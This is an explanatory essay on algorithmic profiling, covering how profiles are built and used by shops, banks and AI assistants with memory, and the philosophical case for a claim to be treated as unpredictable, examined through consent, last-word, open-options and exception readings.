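# Algorithmic profiling and the claim to be treated as unpredictable

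## How profiles are made and used

Algorithmic profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or to predict something about them. A profile is the set of recorded and inferred characteristics that an organisation attaches to someone and uses to decide how to treat them. Shops, banks, insurers, hospitals and social media companies collect data about people, group those whose data look alike, estimate what each person is likely to do, and adjust what they show, offer or charge that person based on their profile. People tend to notice this last step, which is called personalisation. Some critics respond that people have a claim to be treated as unpredictable, meaning that others should leave them room to act differently from what their data suggest. This is a moral demand that no legal system has established as a right.

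Lawyers in Europe start from the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". This includes, in particular, analysing or predicting someone's health, interests, reliability, economic situation, work performance, preferences, behaviour, and location or movements. British law has the same wording, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes in its guidance.

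Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, whether an activity counts as profiling depends heavily on its purpose. A business that counts its customers by age and sex to get an overview of them is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. A speeding fine based on one camera photograph is an automated decision, but it need not involve profiling. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority tracks the driver's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly. An activity can still be profiling if humans are involved.

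### From data to action

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. Some of the data it uses are stated, such as the income and job she enters on a form. Others are observed, meaning that a system records them while she does something else, as when an app logs her location. Others are inferred, meaning that a system derives characteristics she did not state, such as a credit score, from other data. The Article 29 Working Party points out that inferences are new personal data and that people often cannot see them being made. The data can also come from outside the bank's own dealings with her. Data brokers gather records from public and private sources, place people in segments according to their interests, and sell the results to other companies.

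Services have come to rely more on observed data and less on stated data. *Data-Driven Personalisation and the Law* (Kohl, Davey and Eisler, 2019) gives the example of Netflix, which once relied on viewers' film ratings and, after it began streaming, on what they watched. The two can differ a good deal, as when a viewer gives five stars to foreign dramas but spends every evening on sitcoms.

Raw records are awkward to calculate with, so analysts turn them into features, which are numbers or yes-or-no answers: how many payments the applicant missed last year, how long she has held her job. The features go into a model, a rule that takes them in and gives back a prediction. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, set out the usual way to obtain one, known as supervised learning. The bank takes past borrowers whose outcomes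 it already knows. Write *x* for a borrower's features and *y* for what happened, repayment or default. A computer then searches a family of candidate rules for the rule *h* that makes the average error over all *n* past borrowers as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. The bank then applies the chosen rule to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

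People make choices throughout the process that affect who gets a wrong answer, such as the choice to minimise the average error. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example with artificial data in which the rule with the lowest average error was right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. A rule chosen to do as well as possible for whichever group fared worst was right for 83% and 82%. The recorded outcome can also be a stand-in for what people care about. A model meant to predict crime learns from arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes, and arrest rates differ between neighbourhoods for reasons other than crime.

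A profiling system produces a score or a category. A score is a number, such as an estimated 0.71 probability of default. A category is a group of people whom the system treats as alike because their data are similar. Companies often turn scores into categories by choosing a cut-off, for example by counting everyone above 0.5 as high risk. This puts applicants at 0.51 and 0.98 in the same category, but applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 in different ones. The bank, rather than the model, sets the cut-off, usually by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the profit from a good one.

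In the last step, the bank acts on the score by refusing the loan or raising the interest rate. Elsewhere the action may be an advert, a discount, or a warning on a doctor's screen. A member of staff may look at the score before deciding, or the software may decide alone and send the answer. This difference has legal consequences under the GDPR.

Much everyday profiling is done by recommender systems, software that selects and ranks items for each user, such as a feed or a list of products. Kohl and colleagues describe two basic designs, which most services combine. Content-based filtering uses the user's own history. Collaborative filtering finds other users with similar histories and offers what they liked, as in Amazon's line about what other customers bought, so what a person sees depends largely on what strangers did. Facebook reported in 2015 that its average data set for collaborative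 filtering held 100 billion ratings from more than a billion users. The system also records what the person clicks or ignores and uses it to adjust the next selection, both for them and for people like them.

### A shop and its expectant customers

For example, a hypothetical shop wants to predict which of its 10,000 customers are expecting a child. Its model scores each customer based on recent purchases, and the shop flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. It turns out that 620 of those customers are expecting.

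So 62% of the 1,000 flags are right. This figure describes the flagged customers as a group, and it is valuable to the shop. If 800 of all 10,000 customers are expecting, a leaflet about prams sent to a random customer would reach an expectant parent 8% of the time. A leaflet sent to a flagged customer would do so 62% of the time, nearly eight times as often. The model would also have missed 180 expectant customers, which the 62% doesn't reflect because it covers only the people the shop flagged.

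A flagged customer is either pregnant or not. The 62% figure comes from counting people whose purchases resemble hers, and it would be the same whether she was one of the 620 who are pregnant or the 380 who are not. The shop might be able to make a better estimate for her, because the flagged group mixes very high scores with scores that barely made the list. A fact outside the shop's records can also overturn the estimate. If she bought the vitamins and the cot for her sister, the shop's model can't take that into account. She is then an exception, a person for whom a rule that works for most similar people gives the wrong result.

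The shop still has to decide what to send each customer. It sends pram coupons to all 1,000, moves nappies to the top of their home pages and stops sending them wine offers. The 620 who are pregnant and the 380 who are not get the same treatment. For most of the 380 this is a small nuisance, though it could be much worse for someone who has just had a miscarriage. The 620 may also have grounds to object, because the shop has acted on something they did not tell it, possibly before they told their own families. A better model would make that happen more often.

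The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) described how the American retailer Target calculated a "pregnancy prediction" score from customers' purchases. Birth records are usually public, so new parents receive offers from many companies at once. Target wanted to reach expectant parents before its rivals knew that a baby was coming.

Companies can use profiles to set prices as well as to target coupons. Surveillance pricing is the use of data about a person to set the price or discount they see. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings from documents they had ordered several pricing intermediaries to hand over. Staff found that companies can tailor prices using a shopper's precise location, browsing history and even mouse movements. The FTC gave the example, reported by The Record, of a shopper profiled as a new parent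 who sees higher prices for baby products. This example is hypothetical, and the findings don't establish how extensively each intermediary profiles consumers, so they are better evidence of what the tools can do than of what shoppers usually pay.

### Assistants that remember

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now build profiles too. An assistant with memory stores information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. It keeps much of its profile as ordinary sentences about the user, rather than as a row of numbers like the shop's.

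OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024 the assistant could save short notes during a conversation, generally after a strong cue such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. From April 2025 it could also draw on old chats, using a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 goes through many conversations, writes a summary of the user and revises it over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip becomes a note about a past one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

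When the user asks something, software selects the stored details that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. Even a small remark can affect a later answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. In an example from the June 2026 post, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and several famous hawker centres, which are large halls of food stalls. With memory, it plans around wildlife photography and ranks the hawker centres last, because the user dislikes cramped seating.

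Companies differ in what they keep and how. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory of separate topics that the user can open, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for personal accounts, and it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. Google's Gemini relies more on retrieval. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that if a user connects their Google apps, Gemini searches their mail, photos and past activity when a question calls for it, then adds the useful parts to the model's working memory.

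*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. The true share saved without a request may be a little lower than 96%, because the researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save" and would have missed any phrased in other ways. However, they would have to have missed a great many for users to have requested most of the entries. The entries also come from the older system of saved notes.

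Users may not see the whole profile. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five AI assistants the personal details of invented people, then compared each assistant's visible memory page with its answers to direct questions. On average, the questions recovered about 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page showed. The gap was zero for Claude and about 35 points for Microsoft's Copilot.

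This kind of profile ought to be more faithful than the shop's in one respect, because it starts from what the person said. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in the user's own words and context. A true entry can still lead to bad treatment. Venkatachary lists failures that Google has seen or expects. Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, which Google calls "tunnel vision". It may take concert tickets bought for a brother as proof that the user loves heavy metal, or suggest an anniversary dinner to someone who has since divorced. It sometimes recommends a steakhouse a week after the user has said that they don't usually eat steak. These errors come from giving one fact too much weight or keeping it too long, whereas the shop's come mostly from the person's resemblance to other people.

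The profile can be used for advertising as well as for improving answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memories may help to select the adverts shown to users on its Free and Go plans who have personalised adverts switched on. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It does not share conversations with advertisers, and it keeps adverts separate from the answers.

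### The complaint, and why services personalise

Critics object that profiling treats people as if their data had settled who they are. Kohl and colleagues describe the result as "a picture of who someone is based on who they were". Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, argue that a company can anticipate someone's next moves without any active input from that person, whom it sees as "merely becoming the person anticipated by that profile". The objection applies even when the profile is accurate. The traveller in OpenAI's example did dislike cramped seating, but she might have loved a hawker centre, and an itinerary that puts hawker centres last makes her a little less likely to find out.

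Services have commercial reasons to carry on regardless, since users spend longer on a feed that suits them and see more adverts. But the main reason is that people often want personalisation. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, calls the option to connect one's own apps to the assistant "a top user request". Google has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Most people who search for running shoes want particular brands and styles rather than a list of bestsellers, and a vegetarian would rather not repeat that they are vegetarian every time they ask for a recipe.

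## What it would mean to be treated as unpredictable

The claim to be treated as unpredictable covers several demands that are easily confused, none of them an established legal right. Matsumi and Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that existing law deals badly with predictions. Many laws let people correct false data about themselves, but a forecast about next year can't be corrected because it is not yet true or false. Privacy International's campaign page *We may challenge consequential decisions* presents the power to object to and shape one's profile as a goal for data protection laws around the world.

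The claim to be treated as unpredictable concerns what others do with their predictions, so it doesn't depend on people being hard to predict. A barista can easily predict the order of a woman who has bought a flat white every weekday for three years, but still leaves the choice to her by asking what she would like. An insurer may also price a man as a bad risk even though nobody could forecast his driving.

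Treating someone as unpredictable doesn't require believing anything false either. Basu points out in *The Ethics of Expectations* that a teacher can consistently expect her students to do the reading while believing that they won't, because the expectation is about what they should do and the belief is about what they will do. Such a teacher might plan a lesson that works for students who haven't opened the book, and still begin by asking what they made of it.

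### Four readings

The readings below run roughly from the most restrictive to the least. On the consent reading, nobody may make predictions about a person without that person's consent. The duty falls on whoever makes the prediction, and they breach it even if they never act on the result. The person can waive the claim by consenting. Accuracy is no defence and may make matters worse. For example, someone hiding depression has more to fear from software that detects it than from software that guesses.

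Ploug proposed a narrower version, a right not to be subjected to AI profiling based on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. It would cover software that predicts depression from social media posts. Holm (2023), in *Should People Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, objected that if others are going to use predictions to control people, those people may have reason to prefer accurate ones. For example, an employee whom a crude rule marks as unstable would be better off with a more accurate rule. Holm also objected that letting people consent burdens them unfairly, presumably because employers can then pressure them to agree. Ploug defended the proposal in *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). The objection about consent seems more serious for the general version of the claim, since online services routinely ask for consent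 in terms that few people read.

On the last-word reading, people may make predictions but may not let a prediction settle what they offer. The duty falls on whoever makes the offer, so a data broker who sells a credit score does not breach it, but a bank that automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off does. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by NAB Amplify, says that respect includes acknowledging people's "ability to change themselves and their circumstances", a reason that applies even when the prediction is accurate.

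The word "settle" is difficult to apply because a bank could have a clerk look at every score and agree with it every time. A better test than human review is whether anything the applicant says or does now could change the decision.

The closest legal rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, the EU's data protection board reads the article as a ban with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal obligations. Organisations that rely on consent must still offer human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision. This suggests a sensible limit on waiver for the last-word reading, under which a person who agrees to let a machine decide keeps the chance to contest the decision.

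On the open-options reading, services must keep options available even when a person's profile would rule them out, without making the person argue for them. This duty applies to whoever controls the options, such as a shop, a feed or an assistant. It can't require a service to recommend everything equally, because any ranking puts something last.

This reading also holds when the prediction is accurate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models, but concedes that a system built around someone's current preferences may hinder them from developing new ones. Autonomy, on this view, includes being able to form, evaluate and revise preferences as well as satisfy them. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, similarly holds that people need several possible identities open to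 them, whether or not the machine's inferences are correct. A person can waive the claim by asking a service to hide something, but the waiver should be easy to reverse, because the claim is meant to let people change their minds.

Finally, on the exception reading, whoever applies a rule must check whether the person is an exception to it. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, place this duty on the decision-maker and ask for more care as the risk of harm rises. They hold that a decision-maker can breach the duty even if the rule was right about the person. High accuracy across all applicants therefore doesn't excuse skipping the check. However, once the decision-maker has checked properly and has good enough reason to think the rule fits, the person no longer has a complaint and the refusal can stand, whereas on the other readings accuracy can't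 settle the complaint in this way.

Waiver is less straightforward here. Checking may mean asking intrusive questions, and a patient or borrower might reasonably prefer to go without. But a lender could put a waiver in its standard terms, and then none of its borrowers would get a check. It seems best to let people refuse the questions when asked, but not to let them waive the check in advance.

### The readings on four cases

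Four examples show the differences. A barista starts a regular's usual order when she walks in. A streaming service hides horror films from a viewer who has never finished one. A car insurer raises a driver's premium because people with similar data make more claims. A doctor offers bowel cancer screening to every patient who turns 50.

| | Consent | Last word | Open options | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
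| Barista starts the usual order | Forbids it unless she has agreed | Permits it if she can change the order | Permits it | Permits it after a glance |
| Service hides a genre | Forbids it until the viewer agrees | Forbids it if nothing the viewer does brings the genre back | Forbids it | Permits it |
| Insurer raises a premium | Forbids it until the driver agrees | Forbids it if the driver can do nothing to change the price | Permits it unless cover becomes unaffordable | Permits it after a real check |
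| Doctor offers screening by age | Forbids it until the patient agrees | Permits it | Permits it, but younger patients may also have a claim | Permits it if the doctor also considers other risks |

The barista is a problem for the consent reading because he has predicted what a customer wants without asking, and almost nobody thinks he has wronged her. A defender could say that she consented by coming in every day, but the streaming service could say the same about a viewer who keeps logging in. Ploug's version avoids the problem by covering only AI profiling, but that version still needs a reason why a guess is worse when software makes it. A decent reason is that the barista's guess stays in the café, while a company can store its guess for years, combine it with others and sell it.

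The customer may still have a complaint. If she has decided to give up sugar, a half-made caramel latte makes it more awkward to say so. Basu allows that some expectations may be rude or impolite without being wrongs, and this looks like one of them. The barista can avoid the problem by asking "The usual?" before starting the drink.

In the streaming case, the exception reading permits what critics object to. A wrong guess about one viewer does her very little harm, so the service would owe her only a cursory check. But critics object to the hiding itself, even if the viewer really doesn't like horror. Kohl and Eisler write in *Pixelated Person* (2021) that the trouble with profiling lies in its very virtue, the pre-selection of people's choices. The open-options reading captures this complaint best, since it would let the service put horror at the bottom of the page but not remove it from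 search. The consent reading is the strictest at the outset, but it captures the complaint only until the viewer accepts the terms of service. The service can then hide anything, so this reading may protect her least in the long run.

Insurance is harder, because an insurer can't set a price for risk without estimating it. If the driver has to consent before getting a quote, and every insurer asks for the same consent, she can refuse only by giving up driving. The exception reading fits better. An exception here is someone whose own risk is lower than the estimate because of something missing from the data, such as a driver in a bad postcode who takes the car out only on Sundays. The insurer would have to look for such facts before setting the price. Getting through the year without a crash doesn't make a driver an exception, because the insurer never predicted a crash. It charged her for,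 say, a 10% chance of one, and most people with a 10% chance don't crash.

Some people would still object to paying more because of their neighbours. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen proposes a different standard for risk predictions in law enforcement. Citizens should be able to anticipate which variables count against them and act to avoid them. Applied to insurance, this standard would favour pricing by speeding convictions rather than by postcode or year of birth.

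According to *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, a clinic that only sorts patients by age is not profiling them under the GDPR, just as a business that only counts its customers by age is not profiling them. The moral claims cover the clinic even though the legal definition does not, because the clinic assumes that cancer becomes more likely with age. Under the consent reading, the doctor would have to ask permission before drawing an obvious conclusion that could save the patient's life. The other readings allow the invitation, since it adds an option that the patient can decline.

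The readings matter more for a patient of 42 who gets no invitation. On the last-word reading, she should be able to ask for screening and have the doctor consider her request. The open-options reading seems to go further and require the clinic to make screening available to her, which could take appointments from people who need them more. The exception reading gives the most sensible answer, which is that the doctor should ask whether close relatives had bowel cancer and screen her early if her family history puts her at high enough risk.

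### How the claim differs from other rights

Privacy is probably the right people mention most often in this context. Suppose a customer tells a shop that she is pregnant by joining its baby registry. The shop uses the information only for its own website, as she expected, but it stops showing her wine, including the bottles she usually buys for her father. She has a complaint on the open-options reading, but no obvious privacy complaint, since she volunteered the fact and nobody leaked it.

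The claim also covers people whom non-discrimination law may not protect. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical electricity company that groups customers by car model, postcode and year of birth. In one group, 5% of customers will leave with an unpaid debt averaging €1,000, and the other 95% will never miss a payment. The expected loss is €50 per customer, so the company has a reason to ask everyone in the group for a deposit. The 95% would then have money tied up because of other people's debts. The group's members need not share an ethnicity, religion or sex, but the company's treatment of them may still be unfair. The exception reading at least requires the company to look at each customer's payment history.

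A right to an explanation gives people reasons but may not change the decision. Lexxion, a legal publisher, describes an Austrian case in which a mobile operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because of a credit rating from another company, Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the rating worked, and Dun & Bradstreet turned down the request. With a full explanation, CK would have known why the operator had refused but would still have had no contract. On the last-word reading, the operator would also have had to consider something other than the rating, perhaps an offer to pay a few months in advance.

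The closest idea in philosophy to the claim to be treated as unpredictable is the child's right to an open future, which Joel Feinberg described in 1980. Adults have rights, such as choosing a religion, that small children can't yet exercise but that others can violate in advance. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust". Someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would already have violated the baby's right to walk down the pavement later. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the trustee protects these rights partly against the children themselves.

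The right can be at stake even when nobody has built a profile of the person. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at around 14. Leaving school that early closes off many careers to the children, whether or not anyone makes predictions about them.

Millum (2014) argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg's idea, a tempting basis for the open-options reading, is itself poorly supported. Cutting off a baby's legs violates the baby's present right to bodily integrity, so the example does little to establish future rights. Cutting them off also destroys a capacity, which is different from removing an option. People have a right to own property, but that doesn't entitle them to any particular piece of it.

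Millum also argues that a child's future autonomy as an adult doesn't in itself create duties today, because respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now. If Amitabh refused to lend Bailu his pen yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but agrees today, she may borrow it today. A child isn't yet autonomous, so she has no present autonomous decisions to respect.

This last objection doesn't apply to adults, who are already autonomous. If anything, the pen example helps to distinguish good personalisation from bad. A viewer who asks a service to hide horror films has made a decision, which the service should respect until she changes her mind, but one who has abandoned three horror films halfway through hasn't decided anything about the genre.

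Millum's point about options is more troublesome. Feinberg sometimes writes as if children should reach adulthood with as many options open as possible, which no parent could manage, and sometimes as if only certain key options matter. Millum finds the second version more plausible but sees nothing in Feinberg's argument that identifies those options. Defenders of the open-options reading also need to explain which options matter. Presumably a hidden film genre matters less than a job advert that never appears.

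## Whether being predictable makes a person less free

The most ambitious argument for leaving people room to depart from their profiles is that they aren't free without it. Véliz made a version of this argument in a 2021 essay in Wired and again in her book *Prophecy* (2026). According to the summary in IE University's *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, she holds in the essay that being human includes the ability to defy the odds, and that algorithmic predictions undermine this ability.

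### The argument from respect

Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Respecting people includes acknowledging that they can change themselves and their circumstances.
2. Anyone who treats a person according to a forecast, before that person has acted, denies them the chance to defy it.
3. Denying people that chance is a failure to acknowledge that they can change.
4. So treating a person according to a forecast, before they have acted, is a failure of respect.

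The idea that respect includes acknowledging people's ability to change is hard to dispute, since it doesn't require that many of them ever do. The argument depends mainly on what happens when someone acts on a forecast. In Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz, Author of "Privacy is Power" and "Prophecy"* (2026), Véliz contrasts judging people on what they have done with judging them on what an algorithm expects them to do. She thinks people who are refused are harmed twice, because they are turned down over something they haven't done yet and then told that society rewards merit, so the refusal must be their own fault. Acting on the forecast, she says, treats them "as things".

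A bank that rejects a loan application doesn't literally mistake the applicant for an object, so this phrase needs explaining. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) distinguishes our ordinary dealings with people from what Strawson called the objective attitude. In ordinary dealings, people resent insults, feel grateful for favours, argue and forgive, and in doing so they respond to the good or ill will that others show them. In the objective attitude, we step back and see someone as "needing to be treated or managed", as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put it. Strawson thought this attitude appropriate towards some people, and the Open University gives a child and an addict as examples.

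Suppose a man keeps leaving a shared kitchen filthy. His flatmate could complain, listen to his excuses and lose her temper. Or she could say nothing, lock away her good pans and switch to paper plates. The paper plates might work better, but she would be treating him as a problem to work around, like damp. A bank that acts on a forecast alone treats its applicant in a similar way, because it plans around what she will probably do and nothing she might say about it makes any difference.

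However, Strawson did not think that predictability justifies the objective attitude. He argued that even if determinism were true, so that earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything people do, we would have no reason to stop resenting and thanking each other. We make allowances for small children because they can't yet take a full part in ordinary relationships, and determinism doesn't imply that everybody is in that position. So a person could be perfectly predictable and still be someone to reason with. Strawson also accepted that we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for some purposes, such as making policy. For example, a transport planner can forecast the morning rush without insulting anyone.

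### The reliable friend

John Stuart Mill pointed out in *A System of Logic* that we don't feel less free when people who know us well are sure what we will do. We may even resent it when they doubt us. If a woman has visited her mother every Sunday for ten years and her brother asks whether she will bother this week, she has good reason to be offended.

People who keep promises make themselves predictable on purpose. If Dan, who has never broken his word, borrows £200 from a friend and promises to return it on Friday, his friend is certain that he will pay. Dan would have fewer options if he couldn't make himself predictable in this way, because nobody would lend him anything.

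Dan's friend might act on her forecast as well as believe it, for example by buying concert tickets on Thursday because she is counting on Friday's money. Véliz therefore could not set the case aside by replying that she objects only to acting on forecasts. The friend would be treating Dan according to a forecast before he has acted, and he would probably take it as a compliment. He could still let her down, so the premise that acting on a forecast denies people the chance to defy it is too broad. It applies to refusing someone a loan but not to relying on them to repay one.

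Véliz sometimes makes a bolder claim. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she argues that forecasts about people become more accurate because somebody is determining what those people do. In her extreme example, a jailer can easily forecast where a prisoner will be tomorrow. Control does make the prisoner predictable, but a person can be predictable without being under anyone's control, as Dan is. She also writes that we have democracy only when we don't know what is going to happen, such as who will win an election. But voters in a fair election can still throw out a mayor who is 40 points ahead in the polls.

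In *Prophecy* she adds that there are no facts about the future, only guesses. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), objects that two and two will still make four tomorrow, and that the sun will rise in the east. These examples don't involve human conduct, so they don't refute much of her claim, and the argument from respect doesn't depend on it. Theologians have long asked whether people can be free if God already knows what they will do. Mill noted that religious defenders of free will had always thought they can, and he inferred that if divine foreknowledge leaves people free, anybody else's does too. Not every philosopher accepts that divine foreknowledge leaves people free, but a bank's 70% estimate is a much smaller threat to freedom than infallible knowledge would be.

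### Predicting, acting first and power

In Véliz and Green's podcast *Prophecy* (2026), Véliz accepts forecasts about populations, which public health and supply chains need. She rejects forecasts about individuals in decisions about jobs or grants, and even more so in the justice system, because predicting an individual's future creates "a verdict, a sentence". This seems right about a judge or an employer, but wrong about a man in a pub who says his nephew will never hold down a job. His remark is unpleasant, and perhaps unfair, but it doesn't impose a sentence on the nephew.

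Her own theory of predictions helps explain the difference. In Speaking Out of Place's *The Fight for the Future*, she draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them, as when a priest marries a couple. She thinks a prediction is often closer to an order than to a description. But an order only works when the speaker has some power over the listener, and the man in the pub has none.

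Acting before the other person does isn't wrong in itself either. A bus company puts on extra buses before the football crowd comes out, and a host buys oat milk before her vegan guest arrives. Neither takes away anyone's options. A lender can't wait to see whether the borrower repays, because granting the loan means acting on a forecast, just as refusing it does.

The lender can make a stronger objection to Véliz. Suppose it makes £1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £5,000 on each default. If an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, the lender can expect to make £400 (0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £5,000). If she has a 30% chance, it can expect to lose £800. A lender that turns her down at 30% thinks she would probably repay, and may fully accept that she can change. It doesn't want to take the risk, much as a friend might decline to put her savings into your restaurant without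 denying that you are a free agent. So denying someone a chance doesn't always mean failing to acknowledge that they can change.

A single cautious lender that turns her down is only deciding what to do with its own money, but if every lender buys the same score, she can't borrow at all. If the estimate is right, 70 out of 100 applicants like her would have repaid, and none of them gets the chance to show it. Véliz has a similar worry about employers who all filter applications with much the same software.

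It also matters how easily the decision-maker could have asked. Véliz describes Jack, whose data suggest a 70% chance that he smokes. Companies that buy the data treat him as a smoker, and an insurer may charge him more. Jack already knows whether he smokes, so an insurer that doesn't ask him has a much weaker excuse than a lender that can't know whether a borrower will repay.

### Unpredictability as protection from control

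Being predictable can itself give other people power. Garnett (2013), in *Freedom and Unpredictability*, reaches this conclusion through an old dispute about free will. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) hold that a choice is free only if earlier events leave it undetermined, while compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it.

A standard objection to libertarians is that an undetermined choice looks like a random one. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined that Alice decides to tell the truth, and God then winds the universe back a minute and replays it a thousand times. If nothing determines her choice, she lies in some replays and not in others, and we would start to think the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance.

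Garnett focuses on a related problem. Suppose the philosopher Peter Singer has lost his mind and will kill your family unless you immediately press a button that sends £10 to Oxfam. You love your family and can easily spare £10. If you are free only because you might not press the button, your freedom is the chance of doing something stupid and disastrous, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that.

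He then considers whether unpredictability could solve this problem for the libertarian. Most of us feel that free agents must be at least somewhat unpredictable, and that a creature whose every move we could foresee would be more like a machine. But we are unpredictable partly because we can act irrationally, since perfectly rational people would be easier to predict. So anyone who shares the feeling, compatibilists included, seems to have to accept some irrationality as a condition of freedom. The libertarian would then be no worse off than anyone else.

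Garnett concludes that this defence fails, because compatibilists can explain the feeling more simply by pointing out that unpredictable people are harder to control. He takes an example from Derek Parfit, in which a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him because the robber can't tell how he will react. If the robber had a manual to the drug's effects, he could look up "safe-opening" and do whatever the entry required. People don't have to be unpredictable all the time to have this protection, only unpredictable enough overall, so it could be certain that you will press Singer's button without your losing anything that matters.

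Steward (2013), in *Responses*, defends a libertarian view against him but grants that your reasons may settle in advance whether you press the button. Your action still settles other things, such as exactly how your finger moves, so an action can be "entirely predictable" under some descriptions and still be an action. Suppose, though, that Singer specifies the hand, the second and every detail of the push, and you are skilled enough to comply perfectly. She thinks you would still be acting, because you would have to concentrate and could slip. If you strapped your finger to a machine that made the push for you, the push would be a mere movement. On reflection, she suspects that the possibility of slipping is worth having after all, even though you take care not to slip.

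The two still disagree about free will, but neither thinks a predictable act must be unfree. If a shop correctly predicts that a customer will buy nappies on Thursday, she is still the one who buys them.

Garnett's point about control applies to some profiles more than others. He says that controlling someone requires predicting how they will respond to various stimuli. A credit score doesn't help much with that, because it estimates how likely a borrower is to default, not what would make her do something. A gambling company is much closer to being able to control a customer if it has learned that a free £10 bet on the evening of payday brings him back. Because this kind of freedom depends on how hard someone would be to control if anybody tried, the customer has less of it even in weeks when the company sends him nothing.

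A reliable friend can be manipulated too. Your sister may know that you can't refuse a request that mentions your late father, but affection usually stops her from exploiting this, and you probably know as much about her. A gambling company has no affection for its customer, who knows very little about the company.

But Garnett goes too far when he says that people become harder to control the more unpredictable they are. An official with a reputation for refusing every bribe is completely predictable in this respect and very hard to corrupt. People are vulnerable to control when they have a predictable response that somebody else can trigger for their own ends.

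### Spontaneous freedom and the feed

People who want to be unpredictable may just want an afternoon with no plans, and may not be thinking about control. *Spontaneous Freedom* (Gingerich 2022) describes the freedom we have in mind when we say that someone is "free as a bird". Its main example is Peter Walsh in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway*, who has come back to London after years in India. Hardly anyone knows he is there, and as he stands in Trafalgar Square he feels that he could wander off in any direction.

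In Gingerich's account of this experience, Peter doesn't know what he will do next, and neither he nor anyone else has planned it. He feels that the stroll is his own doing, and he is under no obligation to take it. His feeling of freedom also has to be accurate. If an evil genius had arranged for him to fall in love, travel to London and take this walk, Peter would be mistaken to feel free, even if he never found out.

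Determinism doesn't spoil the walk in the same way. Gingerich remarks that learning that determinism was true would bother Peter much less than a lunch appointment. He thinks Peter is deluded if neuroscientists steer his brain, or programmed it when he was a baby, but not if his upbringing or the laws of nature determine the same walk, because only the neuroscientists have written a script for him. This rests on intuitions about invented cases, and he concedes that not everyone will share his idea of what counts as a plan. But it explains why a forecast by itself is harmless. Someone who foresaw the walk and did nothing would have taken nothing from Peter. As Gingerich says, what we do can astonish us even if it wouldn't surprise an omniscient observer.

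Recommender systems are a less clear case because they influence what people do as well as predict it. A woman might open a video app with no plans for the evening and drift from clip to clip until one in the morning. The service picked each clip partly because it predicted that she would keep watching, though the evening may feel to her like Peter's stroll, since nobody told her to watch any of it. The company planned for her to stay, but presumably nobody there planned for her to end up watching any particular clip.

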